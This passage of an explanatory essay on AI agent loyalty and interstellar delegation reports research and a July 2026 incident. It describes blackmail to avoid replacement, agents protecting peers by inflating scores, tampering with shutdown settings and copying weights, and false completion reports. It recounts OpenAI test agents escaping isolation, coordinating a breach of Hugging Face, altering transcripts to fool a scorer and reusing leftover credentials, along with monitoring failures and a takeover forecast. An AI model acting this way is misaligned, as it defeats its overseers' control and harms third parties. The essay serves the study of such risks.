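Most tests of loyalty put a model in an invented situation where serving its principal conflicts with something else. In an early example, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task and found that both models sometimes overrode their principal's wishes.

In 2025, Anthropic tested how 16 models from several developers behaved in a fictional company, where they could read and send emails without approval. In the best-known scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer do this in the test.

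The newer models may do better because they are more loyal, or because they are better at recognising a test that has been famous since 2025. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking, or it may treat an implausible story as fiction and write a different ending.

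Højmark and colleagues found that one model chose what users wanted over what the grader seemed to want. This looks loyal, but the model's stated reason was that graders would reward siding with the users.

An agent can also serve other AI agents instead of its principal. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave each model ordinary jobs that would lead to the shutdown of another model it had worked with before. Some models inflated the other model's score, tampered with the shutdown settings or copied its weights to another machine, although nobody had asked them to protect it.

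A model might do this out of something like loyalty to the other model. It might also have learned to avoid irreversible acts, or be imitating a loyal robot from fiction. For a distant principal, these motives have similar results. If the agent at Alpha Centauri has to scrap a faulty helper and report on the others, any of these motives could lead it to spare the helper and send a false report.

Helping another agent isn't disloyal in itself, but it becomes a problem when it conflicts with what the principal asked for, as it did outside the laboratory in the July 2026 breach.

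All these conflicts take place within minutes or hours. A model that refuses to protect a helper it met in one short exercise might act differently after working with it for twenty years, and no experiment has lasted that long.

### Goals over long tasks and hand-offs

An agent that starts with the right goal may later drift from it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then put them under pressure from competing goals. They measured how far each agent's behaviour differed from its behaviour without this pressure. All the agents they tested drifted more when a long task required them to adapt and their environment pushed them towards another goal.

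The study also looked at agents that had pursued another goal as a step towards their own. At Alpha Centauri, an agent might spend years building power plants so that it can later refine metal. The risk is that it keeps building them when it should have started refining.

Arike and colleagues followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At 50 tokens a second, an agent would process that many in about 33 minutes. Thirty years is more than 400,000 times as long. The experiment can detect an agent that drifts quickly, but it provides very little evidence about one that drifts slowly.

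More recent models do better on their own. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents that had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. They held to this goal well even under pressure to abandon it. But when they received the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to return to it.

This resembles one agent handing a half-finished job to another. It differs from an orchestrator giving orders to a sub-agent, because here the second agent still had the right goal and went wrong by following the example in the record. In a chain of agents, a single weak agent could mislead stronger ones after it.

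The earlier estimate for chains of helpers, each 95% reliable, assumed that no later link can restore a lost mandate. Now suppose each new helper has a chance of noticing that its predecessor went wrong and returning to the original goal. In a long chain, the probability that any given helper has the right goal then settles at a fixed level:

| Chance that a helper corrects an inherited error | Probability that a helper far down the chain has the right goal |
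|---|---|
| 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% |

Even a modest ability to correct errors therefore matters a great deal, and *Inherited Goal Drift* often found it missing. A principal could protect this ability by giving every helper the original instructions and a short factual summary of earlier work instead of the full record. The helper would then see less bad behavior to copy, but it would also lose some of what its predecessors had learned, and someone would have to write the summary honestly.

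It isn't always good for the principal when an agent holds firmly to a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents currently can't stay with a goal over long periods, which limits the harm they can do by deception. For example, an agent that secretly pursued high sensor readings would be safer if it kept losing track of that goal.

### Obeying people who are not the principal

In most of these experiments, a researcher designed the conflict in advance. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a less scripted and more realistic exercise. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents ran on language models, had memories that lasted from day to day, and could use email, the chat service Discord, files and a command line. Some researchers made ordinary requests and others tried to make the agents misbehave.

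Each agent had an owner, but agents also obeyed other people. Some disclosed sensitive information or carried out destructive commands. An outsider could exploit an agent by pretending to be someone else. In one of the worst outcomes, an outsider gained partial control of a system. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

The agents did not give in every time, and the paper reports some of the failed attempts alongside its eleven case studies. The study was exploratory and the researchers were looking for weaknesses, so it shows that the agents can go wrong in these ways but does not measure how often they would in normal use. It also did not compare the agents with human assistants, who fall for impostors too.

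Digital signatures could stop many of the impostors, but only if an agent insists on them, and an agent that tries to help whoever is talking to it may not. Developers train most models to help the person in the conversation, who for an ordinary chatbot is usually the principal. At an industrial site with hundreds of helpers, most of the messages an agent receives would come from someone other than its principal.

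In several cases, the agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. The researchers could discover this because they had access to the machines as well as the reports. A principal on Earth would not have that access, and it could not tell whether a false report came from a mistake, a wish to please or an order from a stranger.

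## The July 2026 incident: agents that served each other's aims

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI owned the machines the agents ran on, kept records of what they did, and could have stopped them at any time. A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

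Two long accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which also covers the months before the incident. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what the agents did and what they wrote in their reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them to investigate and gave them free use of its models, but did not pay them.

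### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

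Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, and 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a software service they all used. On 8 July, one of them posted a request for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

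Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents spent most of their remaining effort trying to deceive the scorer they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how it worked. Experiments had already shown that a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behavior, and in this incident a false belief about a grader helped cause the break-in at Hugging Face.

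The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% quickly joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly.

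### A coordinator nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and left it to continue the research. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and many of the agents that accepted them passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

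The coordinator's share of assignments was closer to 20% on the first day and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other self-appointed coordinators were directing most of the attack on Hugging Face.

In the economic models, a principal needs wages, penalties or a well-chosen agent to get its work done. This coordinator had no authority from OpenAI and nothing to pay with, yet other agents did what it asked. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to divide work among sub-agents through an official tool, and the habit of collaborating spread to situations where the tool was switched off. In rare cases, agents in training had improvised their own channels, and the training had rewarded them for it.

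The calculation for long chains assumed that each link might lose a little of the principal's mandate. In this incident, OpenAI's mandate was missing from the first link, and the agents further down often served the coordinator's aims faithfully.

The agents also developed rules for working together. They marked who owned a job, and they could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages digitally. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Agents could use the signatures to check that two messages came from the same agent, but not that any of the orders had come from OpenAI.

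### Risking their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers for these, usually among agents that had little budget left or had already seen their flag. The agents called those that had seen their flag "poisoned", because they expected the imaginary scorer to fail them whatever they did next.

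One agent agreed to an experiment that would probably make its own task unwinnable, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent had nothing left to lose and that the result could "save hundreds". The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its budget but that fairness required it to go ahead, and it appears to have done so. A different agent was urged to try an experiment that might crash its system. It said it would report back, but its record ends just after the experiment.

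These agents may have given up less than it seems, since many believed they had already failed. But one that still had a very large budget also agreed to stop early after others told it to go ahead. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment, however, deleted its own version minutes before submitting its task because it judged the risk of failing too high.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have joined because they thought the attack would help with a problem they shared, rather than mainly to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

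### Objections that rarely stopped anyone

The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. In the transcripts they checked, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that considered the attack part of its task, and many agents noted that it was not. One agent acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least one agent saw that another was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face and refused to take part. A second agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It left the machines running for ethical reasons but kept exploring with stolen credentials.

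Another agent found a way to send email and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access. It was unsure whether this would count as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), so it asked on the board for consent or a veto. An agent that was probably involved in the attack vetoed the idea, and the first agent obeyed. The veto limited what the agents did, but the first agent had sought permission from its peers instead of its principal. In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

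None of the agents alerted a human. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify, but didn't look for another way to report what it had seen. Giving agents an easy way to reach their principal would remove the second excuse, though it might not help with agents that regard reporting as somebody else's job.

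### Nine days behind

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack:

| Date | What OpenAI or its systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
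| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service, erased the board and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff had learned that Hugging Face had suffered a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the internal network | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

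Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem after the outage in early July. Erasing the board removed the messages, but the research model had been in training while the board existed. Agents set up a new board within about a day of the restart.

Some of the delay occurred inside OpenAI. Responders knew about the message board in June, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent in early July to the leaders who handled incidents. When a principal is an organisation, information has to reach someone who understands it and has the power to act.

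OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got confidential data out of a Hugging Face server. A radio signal would take the same nine days to reach the agents and return if they were about 26 times as far away as Neptune. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

By the time OpenAI responded, the attack was over. Many of the agents, including all the leading coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face had shut out the rest on 13 July. Meanwhile, other agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping one group of agents may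 not be enough, because other agents can use the tools it leaves behind.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, it mainly monitored the reasoning of coding agents in everyday internal use, rather than research runs like these. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and people who saw the 27 June alert had already decided that the test could continue.

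### Whose aims did the agents serve?

The reassuring interpretation is that the agents were cheating on a test and the cheating escalated. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The agents showed little sign of trying to deceive people, and a few avoided causing unnecessary damage. They also lacked the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. In preliminary experiments, adding the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its former level.

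That is a large reduction, but it may not be enough when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have attacked. The board began with a single request for help, and agents that might not have attacked alone joined once others had started. The scenario may also be less unusual than OpenAI suggests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. An agent exploring another star system would almost certainly face impossible tasks and would need to be persistent.

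Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal assessment published after the investigation. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved single agents editing a test or finding an answer file, whereas this one involved more than a thousand agents working together on long projects. Cotra expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to stay hidden inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled how it developed AI.

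Cotra's "halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and her forecast depends on a change in what agents try to do. These agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool human investigators. The incident supports her view of agents' ability to organise, but provides much less evidence about whether they would adopt such a plan.

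The incident is discouraging for a principal that hopes its agents will be loyal because it made them. OpenAI had made both models, and they still worked together against its instructions. Their common origin may even have helped them cooperate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense, perhaps because the same or similar models were working on similar problems. The agents also shared discoveries freely and rarely left the common work to others. This is close to the cooperation Wei Dai predicted among copies of one AI, but without the loyalty to an owner. We can't tell how much their common origin contributed, because no agents from other companies were there for comparison. Their shared problem and their training in teamwork could explain much of the cooperation.

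### Agents investigating agents

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read every transcript, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They estimate that this work used about $400,000 of computing credits.

The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught the model lying, but are not confident they would have. It was also one of the models involved in the attack, so it may have shared the flaws it was meant to find.

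The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had altered parts of about 7% of them, generally as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. The investigators' first scan for deception missed these changes, but a later one found them. All the examples they found were small and obvious, and more skilful changes would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs. A principal that depends on its agents' records would need at least one set that the agents cannot change.

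OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and focused almost entirely on the last week. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents.

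The figures on how many agents took part are fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace nearly all of a random sample of messages to agents in their collection. The evidence on motives is weaker, because it comes from the agents' written reasoning, which can be incomplete, and one model did most of the interpretation.

### Shortening the delay

OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives, and paused some other training. It called the incident a "warning shot", according to IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its tests and is extending its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation. It eventually aims to cover every model that can use tools. As part of its public response, Anthropic signed an open letter with more than 100 other companies, according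 to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The letter warned that time was limited to prepare for more widespread and sophisticated AI-powered attacks.

Several of OpenAI's changes are meant to reduce delay. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. If these changes work, the company will respond in about an hour instead of nine days.

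At Alpha Centauri, only the automatic stop could work in time, and the agents would be able to reach the monitor that triggers it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own network, the secrets they could read included credentials for its security monitoring tool.

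## Would an AI refuse to expand because it could not trust its agents?

A principal that has too little reason to trust distant agents can decide not to send any. The question posed in *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion* is whether a superintelligent AI would come to that decision by itself. It concerns a "Ruler", an AI that controls the civilisation that built it. The argument for staying home goes roughly like this:

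1. Large operations far away need deputies that can make their own decisions. The larger, more distant and more complex the operation, the more freedom they need.
2. The Ruler can't be certain that its deputies will stay loyal. Making them much less intelligent than itself doesn't solve this, because an intelligence at the human level is enough to build a superintelligence.
3. An enemy can forge or jam the messages between the Ruler and its deputies.
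4. A disloyal deputy could cost the Ruler everything, while the return on expansion might take hundreds of millions of years. The Ruler already has its best source of energy, its own star.

A rational Ruler would therefore stay home. It might send out simple probes and run operations close enough to supervise, but it would stop everyone else from leaving, since any emigrant could become a rival.

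The forum post allows for exceptions. A Ruler might expand if it cared about some other goal more than its own power and security, and a Ruler whose star is ageing might have to move. The post also suggests that peace among people may depend on their ability to hurt one another, as in nuclear deterrence. A Ruler that refuses to be vulnerable can't keep peace with its deputies this way.

*Rogue ASI Can't Stay Aligned to Itself* reaches the same conclusion by considering how a superintelligence (ASI) would supervise a fleet of agents. More capable agents need more supervision, and an agent that is safe to leave alone can't accomplish much. The ASI could appoint supervisors, but a supervisor that defects can take its subordinates with it. If the ASI supervises every agent itself, it has less attention left for other work, including its own defence. Rebels could pretend to obey and use the communication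 delay to strike before the ASI could respond. Almost every rebellion would fail, but only one would have to succeed.

The danger from supervisors is plausible. In the July 2026 incident, an agent with no formal authority handed out hundreds of assignments, and a supervisor would have that authority from the start.

### How much freedom does a probe need?

Not all distant work needs a deputy that could rebel. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, describe four types of probe:

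| Type | Task | What it must decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a planned survey of a system already studied from home | How to handle faults and which observations to put first |
| Philosopher | Investigate an unfamiliar system | What to study, which theories to test and what equipment to build |
| Founder | Build habitats or transform a planet | How to design, build and test large structures from local materials |
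| Ambassador | Make contact with an alien intelligence | How to interpret it, what to reveal and when to withdraw |

Even an Explorer at Alpha Centauri couldn't wait for orders whenever something unexpected happened, but it would have specific objectives and limited freedom. Hein and Baxter expect such a machine to perform very badly in surroundings unlike those in its training data.

A Philosopher would avoid this limit by learning and redesigning itself. One design they consider is a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its goals, once it proves that the change will bring it more reward. They leave open how anyone could be sure a probe that rewrites its own goals would not do harm.

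Hein and Baxter think most interstellar missions don't need general intelligence, though a Founder would need it. A Ruler could therefore explore other stars with machines too limited to plot against it, but it would have to give up most mines, factories and colonies. The site at Alpha Centauri would need a Founder. A probe that copies itself is harder to classify because it must adapt its design to whatever ores it finds, which Hein and Baxter regard as the main challenge for its AI.

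### Copies, simpler deputies and mutual supervision

A reply to *Rogue ASI Can’t Stay Aligned to Itself* proposes that the ASI send a copy of itself to each new system, along with a fleet of less capable machines. For simpler jobs, it could strip a copy down to the necessary abilities and inspect it thoroughly. Several reduced copies could supervise one another. If one took over a system anyway, loyal systems would surround it.

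Copying errors would be negligible, as the earlier calculation showed, but copies that each wanted their own survival would be rivals from the start. The essay argues that even loyal copies will diverge as their circumstances differ. One might decide it knows a better way to achieve the original goal, and persuade others. Fighting would then take resources from supervision and make further rebellions easier.

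Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a partial remedy. An institution run by artificial general intelligence could store copies of the AI's original weights in many places and reload them to check later versions. At a colony, the reloaded original could catch a successor whose goals had drifted, but it would miss any bad goal the two shared. It would also lack everything the colony had learned since launch, so it might mistake good judgement for disloyalty.

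Mutual supervision can help a great deal if deputies fail independently. Suppose each system has three deputies, and each deputy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning disloyal in a given year. If two loyal deputies can always overpower and replace the third, the Ruler loses the system only when at least two turn in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. But if all three have the same flaw, or one can persuade the others to join it, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents joined one another's attack far more often than they restrained it.

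### One defection per million colony-years

Suppose the Ruler settles 1,000 systems and each has a one in a million chance of defecting in any year. Over 1,000 years, that makes a million colony-years, so the Ruler should expect one defection. If the colonies fail independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

To bring this down to 1%, the yearly chance for each colony would have to be about 1 in 100 million. Having many chances therefore does help the rebels, but the calculation doesn't measure how much the Ruler would lose.

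In the worst case, any rebel conquers all the other systems, including the Ruler's own. A Ruler that stays at home controls one system, while one that expands has a 37% chance of still controlling 1,001 systems after 1,000 years, or 368 on average. A Ruler that only wanted to control as many systems as possible on average should therefore expand, even though it would probably lose everything.

After about 6,900 years, however, the average falls to one system, and from then on staying at home would have been better. The argument for staying at home therefore holds only if the Ruler plans far ahead or puts its own survival above almost any gain.

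It also matters whether the colonies fail independently. In the example, each colony has a 0.1% chance of defecting within 1,000 years. If one shared flaw accounts for all of that risk, there is a 0.1% chance that every colony defects and a 99.9% chance that none does. The chance that the Ruler loses all its colonies is then:

| | One rebel can conquer the rest | A rebel can hold only its own system |
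|---|---|---|
| Colonies fail independently | 63% | Practically zero |
| All colonies share one flaw | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If one rebel could conquer the rest, the Ruler should prefer identical deputies, because they create the fewest separate chances of a rebellion. If rebels can't spread, it should prefer varied deputies and expect to lose about one colony in 1,000. Real copies would be between identical and varied, since they would share their original flaws but acquire different ones as they learned.

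### Can one rebel conquer the rest?

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, summarises an analysis of war in space by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. It imagines two neighbouring galaxies, about 2.5 million light years apart, each home to a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars. The attacker has three main weapons:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning. If a whole galaxy's stars powered one beam, it could deliver about 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in roughly a thousandth of a second. But the attacker has to aim using a view of the target that will be 5 million years old when the beam arrives.
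- **Projectiles** travelling close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. At 90% of the speed of light, though, they give a defender who sees the launch more than 250,000 years to prepare. A small push from a defensive laser is enough to make one miss.
- **Invasion fleets** have to slow down on arrival, which makes them easy to see, and then fight far from their supplies.

Wiblin concludes that a defender has a strong advantage if it is technologically mature, well prepared and spread over many moving habitats. A young civilisation, or one concentrated around a few stars and planets, remains vulnerable.

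The defender's advantage would be smaller between neighbouring stars. A projectile sent from Alpha Centauri at 90% of the speed of light would reach the Sun only about six months after the light from its launch. By the time a laser beam arrived, the view used to aim it would be 8.8 years old. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of that period, it would be about 280,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected, so small habitats could still dodge, but a planet or a large structure around a star could not.

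This weakens the case for staying at home. A Ruler that keeps everything around one star has no disloyal colonies to fear, but it is the kind of concentrated target Wiblin describes as vulnerable. Spreading out would protect it from enemies elsewhere but create more potential enemies among its deputies.

A strong defence would also protect rebels. The Ruler could probably never recover a lost colony, and going by the economic models, late punishment would be a weak deterrent. If the colony was on the frontier, it could settle systems that the Ruler hadn't reached. Distance also does not protect against persuasion. A rebel that found an argument or software attack that worked on one copy could send it to the others at the speed of light, and it might work on all of them.

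### Why we see no aliens

Both versions of the stay-at-home argument are possible answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when they have had ample time to spread. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan 2019) reports estimates that machines that build copies of themselves at each star could explore the whole Milky Way in as little as ten million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so one civilisation that sent out such probes could have filled the galaxy with them long ago.

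An answer based on distrust therefore has to apply to nearly every civilisation. Suppose each one has a 99% chance of staying at home, independently of the others. If there have been 100 civilisations in the galaxy, the chance that all of them stayed at home is 37%. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) mentions an optimistic estimate of 42,000 civilisations able to communicate. Even if each of these had only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of expanding, the chance that all of them stayed at home would be one half.

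Different Rulers' decisions might not be independent, because if the argument is sound, every rational Ruler with similar goals would reach the same conclusion. But the argument would also have to apply to civilisations that never build a Ruler, and to any Ruler that values expansion more than its own security.

The Ruler does answer an objection to a 1983 proposal by Carl Sagan and William Newman, who suggested that civilisations would choose not to build self-replicating probes because of the danger. Forgan objects that civilisations are not unified, so a few people with the right technology could break any ban. According to Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a civilisation will refrain from colonising only if no part of it wants to colonise or if it has coordinated around a rule against it. A Ruler could enforce that rule, but it would have to do so without a single lapse for as long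 as the civilisation lasted.

Fear of rivals might also push the Ruler to expand. Wiblin expects that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a Ruler that stays at home might find itself surrounded by a civilisation that took the risk. If it sees a 1% chance of ruin from its own deputies and a 2% chance of ruin from a rival that expands first, expanding is the safer choice. The forum post discusses an alternative in which the Ruler uses its star's energy to power a weapon against its neighbours. But the Ruler might not learn of a threat until years after a neighbour had armed, and the neighbour could shoot back.

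A Ruler that stayed at home might still be visible. Hanson and his co-authors, whose work Centauri Dreams discusses, call aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Aliens that don't do all three are "quiet". A Ruler that enclosed its star to collect energy would be quiet, but astronomers could look for the structure's waste heat. Finding several such stars with no colonies around them would be much better evidence for the argument than an empty sky, which has many other possible explanations.

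### Machines that wear out over generations

Self-replicating probes might fail even if they stayed loyal. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that their machinery could deteriorate even if their software never changed. A slightly inaccurate tool makes a slightly worse one, and the errors accumulate with each generation.

In Kowald's toy model, each generation works 95% as well as the one before, and a probe can't reproduce once its performance falls to 10% of the original. After n generations, performance S and the years T needed to build the next probe are

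S = 0.95ⁿ and T = 425 / (S − 0.1).

The first generation takes 500 years to reproduce and the thirtieth takes about 3,700. By the forty-fifth, performance has fallen below 10%. With stars 5 light years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light years from home.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid this, but his answer to the Fermi paradox assumes that nobody would want to. Extra accuracy makes a probe larger and slower to reproduce, and beings that live for a few thousand years at most would have little interest in results that arrive much later. That may be true of many biological species, but an AI with no fixed lifespan and a long-term goal would have a reason to accept those drawbacks for the sake of accuracy.

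*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) rejects Kowald's explanation, arguing that preserving the probes' instructions intact eliminates the cumulative errors. Perfect instructions alone would not make worn tools accurate, but a probe could measure new parts against something that doesn't wear out, such as a wavelength of light. The paper also points out that expansion continues as long as probes reproduce faster than they fail. If each probe built two others and 40% of them failed, one probe would have more than 3,600 working descendants in the forty-fifth generation. This assumes a constant failure rate, whereas in Kowald's model the rate would rise as the machines deteriorated.

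### Probes that prey on other probes

A mutation might also lead some probes to treat others as raw material. Forgan tested whether such predators could explain why we see no probes. He modelled a network of 500 stars, each with its own populations of predators and prey, and let both travel between neighbouring stars. The populations sometimes rose and fell in cycles and sometimes settled at steady levels. In both cases large numbers of prey typically survived, so Forgan concludes that predators don't solve the paradox.

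In Forgan's model, predators starve without prey, as foxes would without rabbits. Chen and colleagues object that a mutant probe could probably still mine asteroids. With x as the number of original probes and y as the number of mutants, their model is

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

The originals reproduce at rate α, mutants consume them at a rate set by β, and a small fraction B turn into mutants. Mutants gain from eating originals at a rate set by δ, break down at rate γ and reproduce from ordinary materials at rate A. If A is greater than γ, the mutants increase even without prey. Once the number of mutants, y, exceeds (α − B)/β, the originals decline until none are left. The total number of probes still grows exponentially, so the galaxy fills up.

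Some of the original probes may survive even if others mutate into predators. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes the probes as a disk spreading out from home. A predator that appears later starts its own disk, which can't overtake the edge of the first if both spread at the same speed. The predators could take over the interior while unmutated probes continued outwards, unless another mutation occurred at the edge. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) criticises parts of Wiley's case against dangerous mutations but agrees that fear of them would not stop every civilisation from building such probes.

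In the model by Chen and colleagues, expansion succeeds, but the principal's goal can disappear completely. That loss matters greatly to the principal that launched the probes, but it hardly affects the Fermi paradox, because we should see the surviving probes whether they are originals or mutants.

They also consider a "kill code" that would disable any probe that had mutated too far to recognise the originals as its own kind, but warn that it could backfire. Linking a probe's ability to gather materials to its ability to recognise its relatives makes it more likely that one mutation damages both. This could produce predators that feed only on the originals, and the total number of probes would then stop growing exponentially.

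Chen and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the kill code and letting the mutants take over, since the designer of such probes wants rapid growth. That makes sense if the aim is as many probes as possible. A principal that wants the probes to do a particular job might prefer to include the kill code, because even if it failed, it would at least slow the spread of machines that no longer served the principal.

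### A nightwatchman on every probe

A civilisation could also expand without trusting its colonists by sending something to restrain them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea from a suggestion in AI 2040, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does little else.

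The watchman would mainly prevent three things:

- **A wasteful race for resources.** Colonists might seize what belongs to others, or burn up whole stars' worth of energy to claim new territory first.
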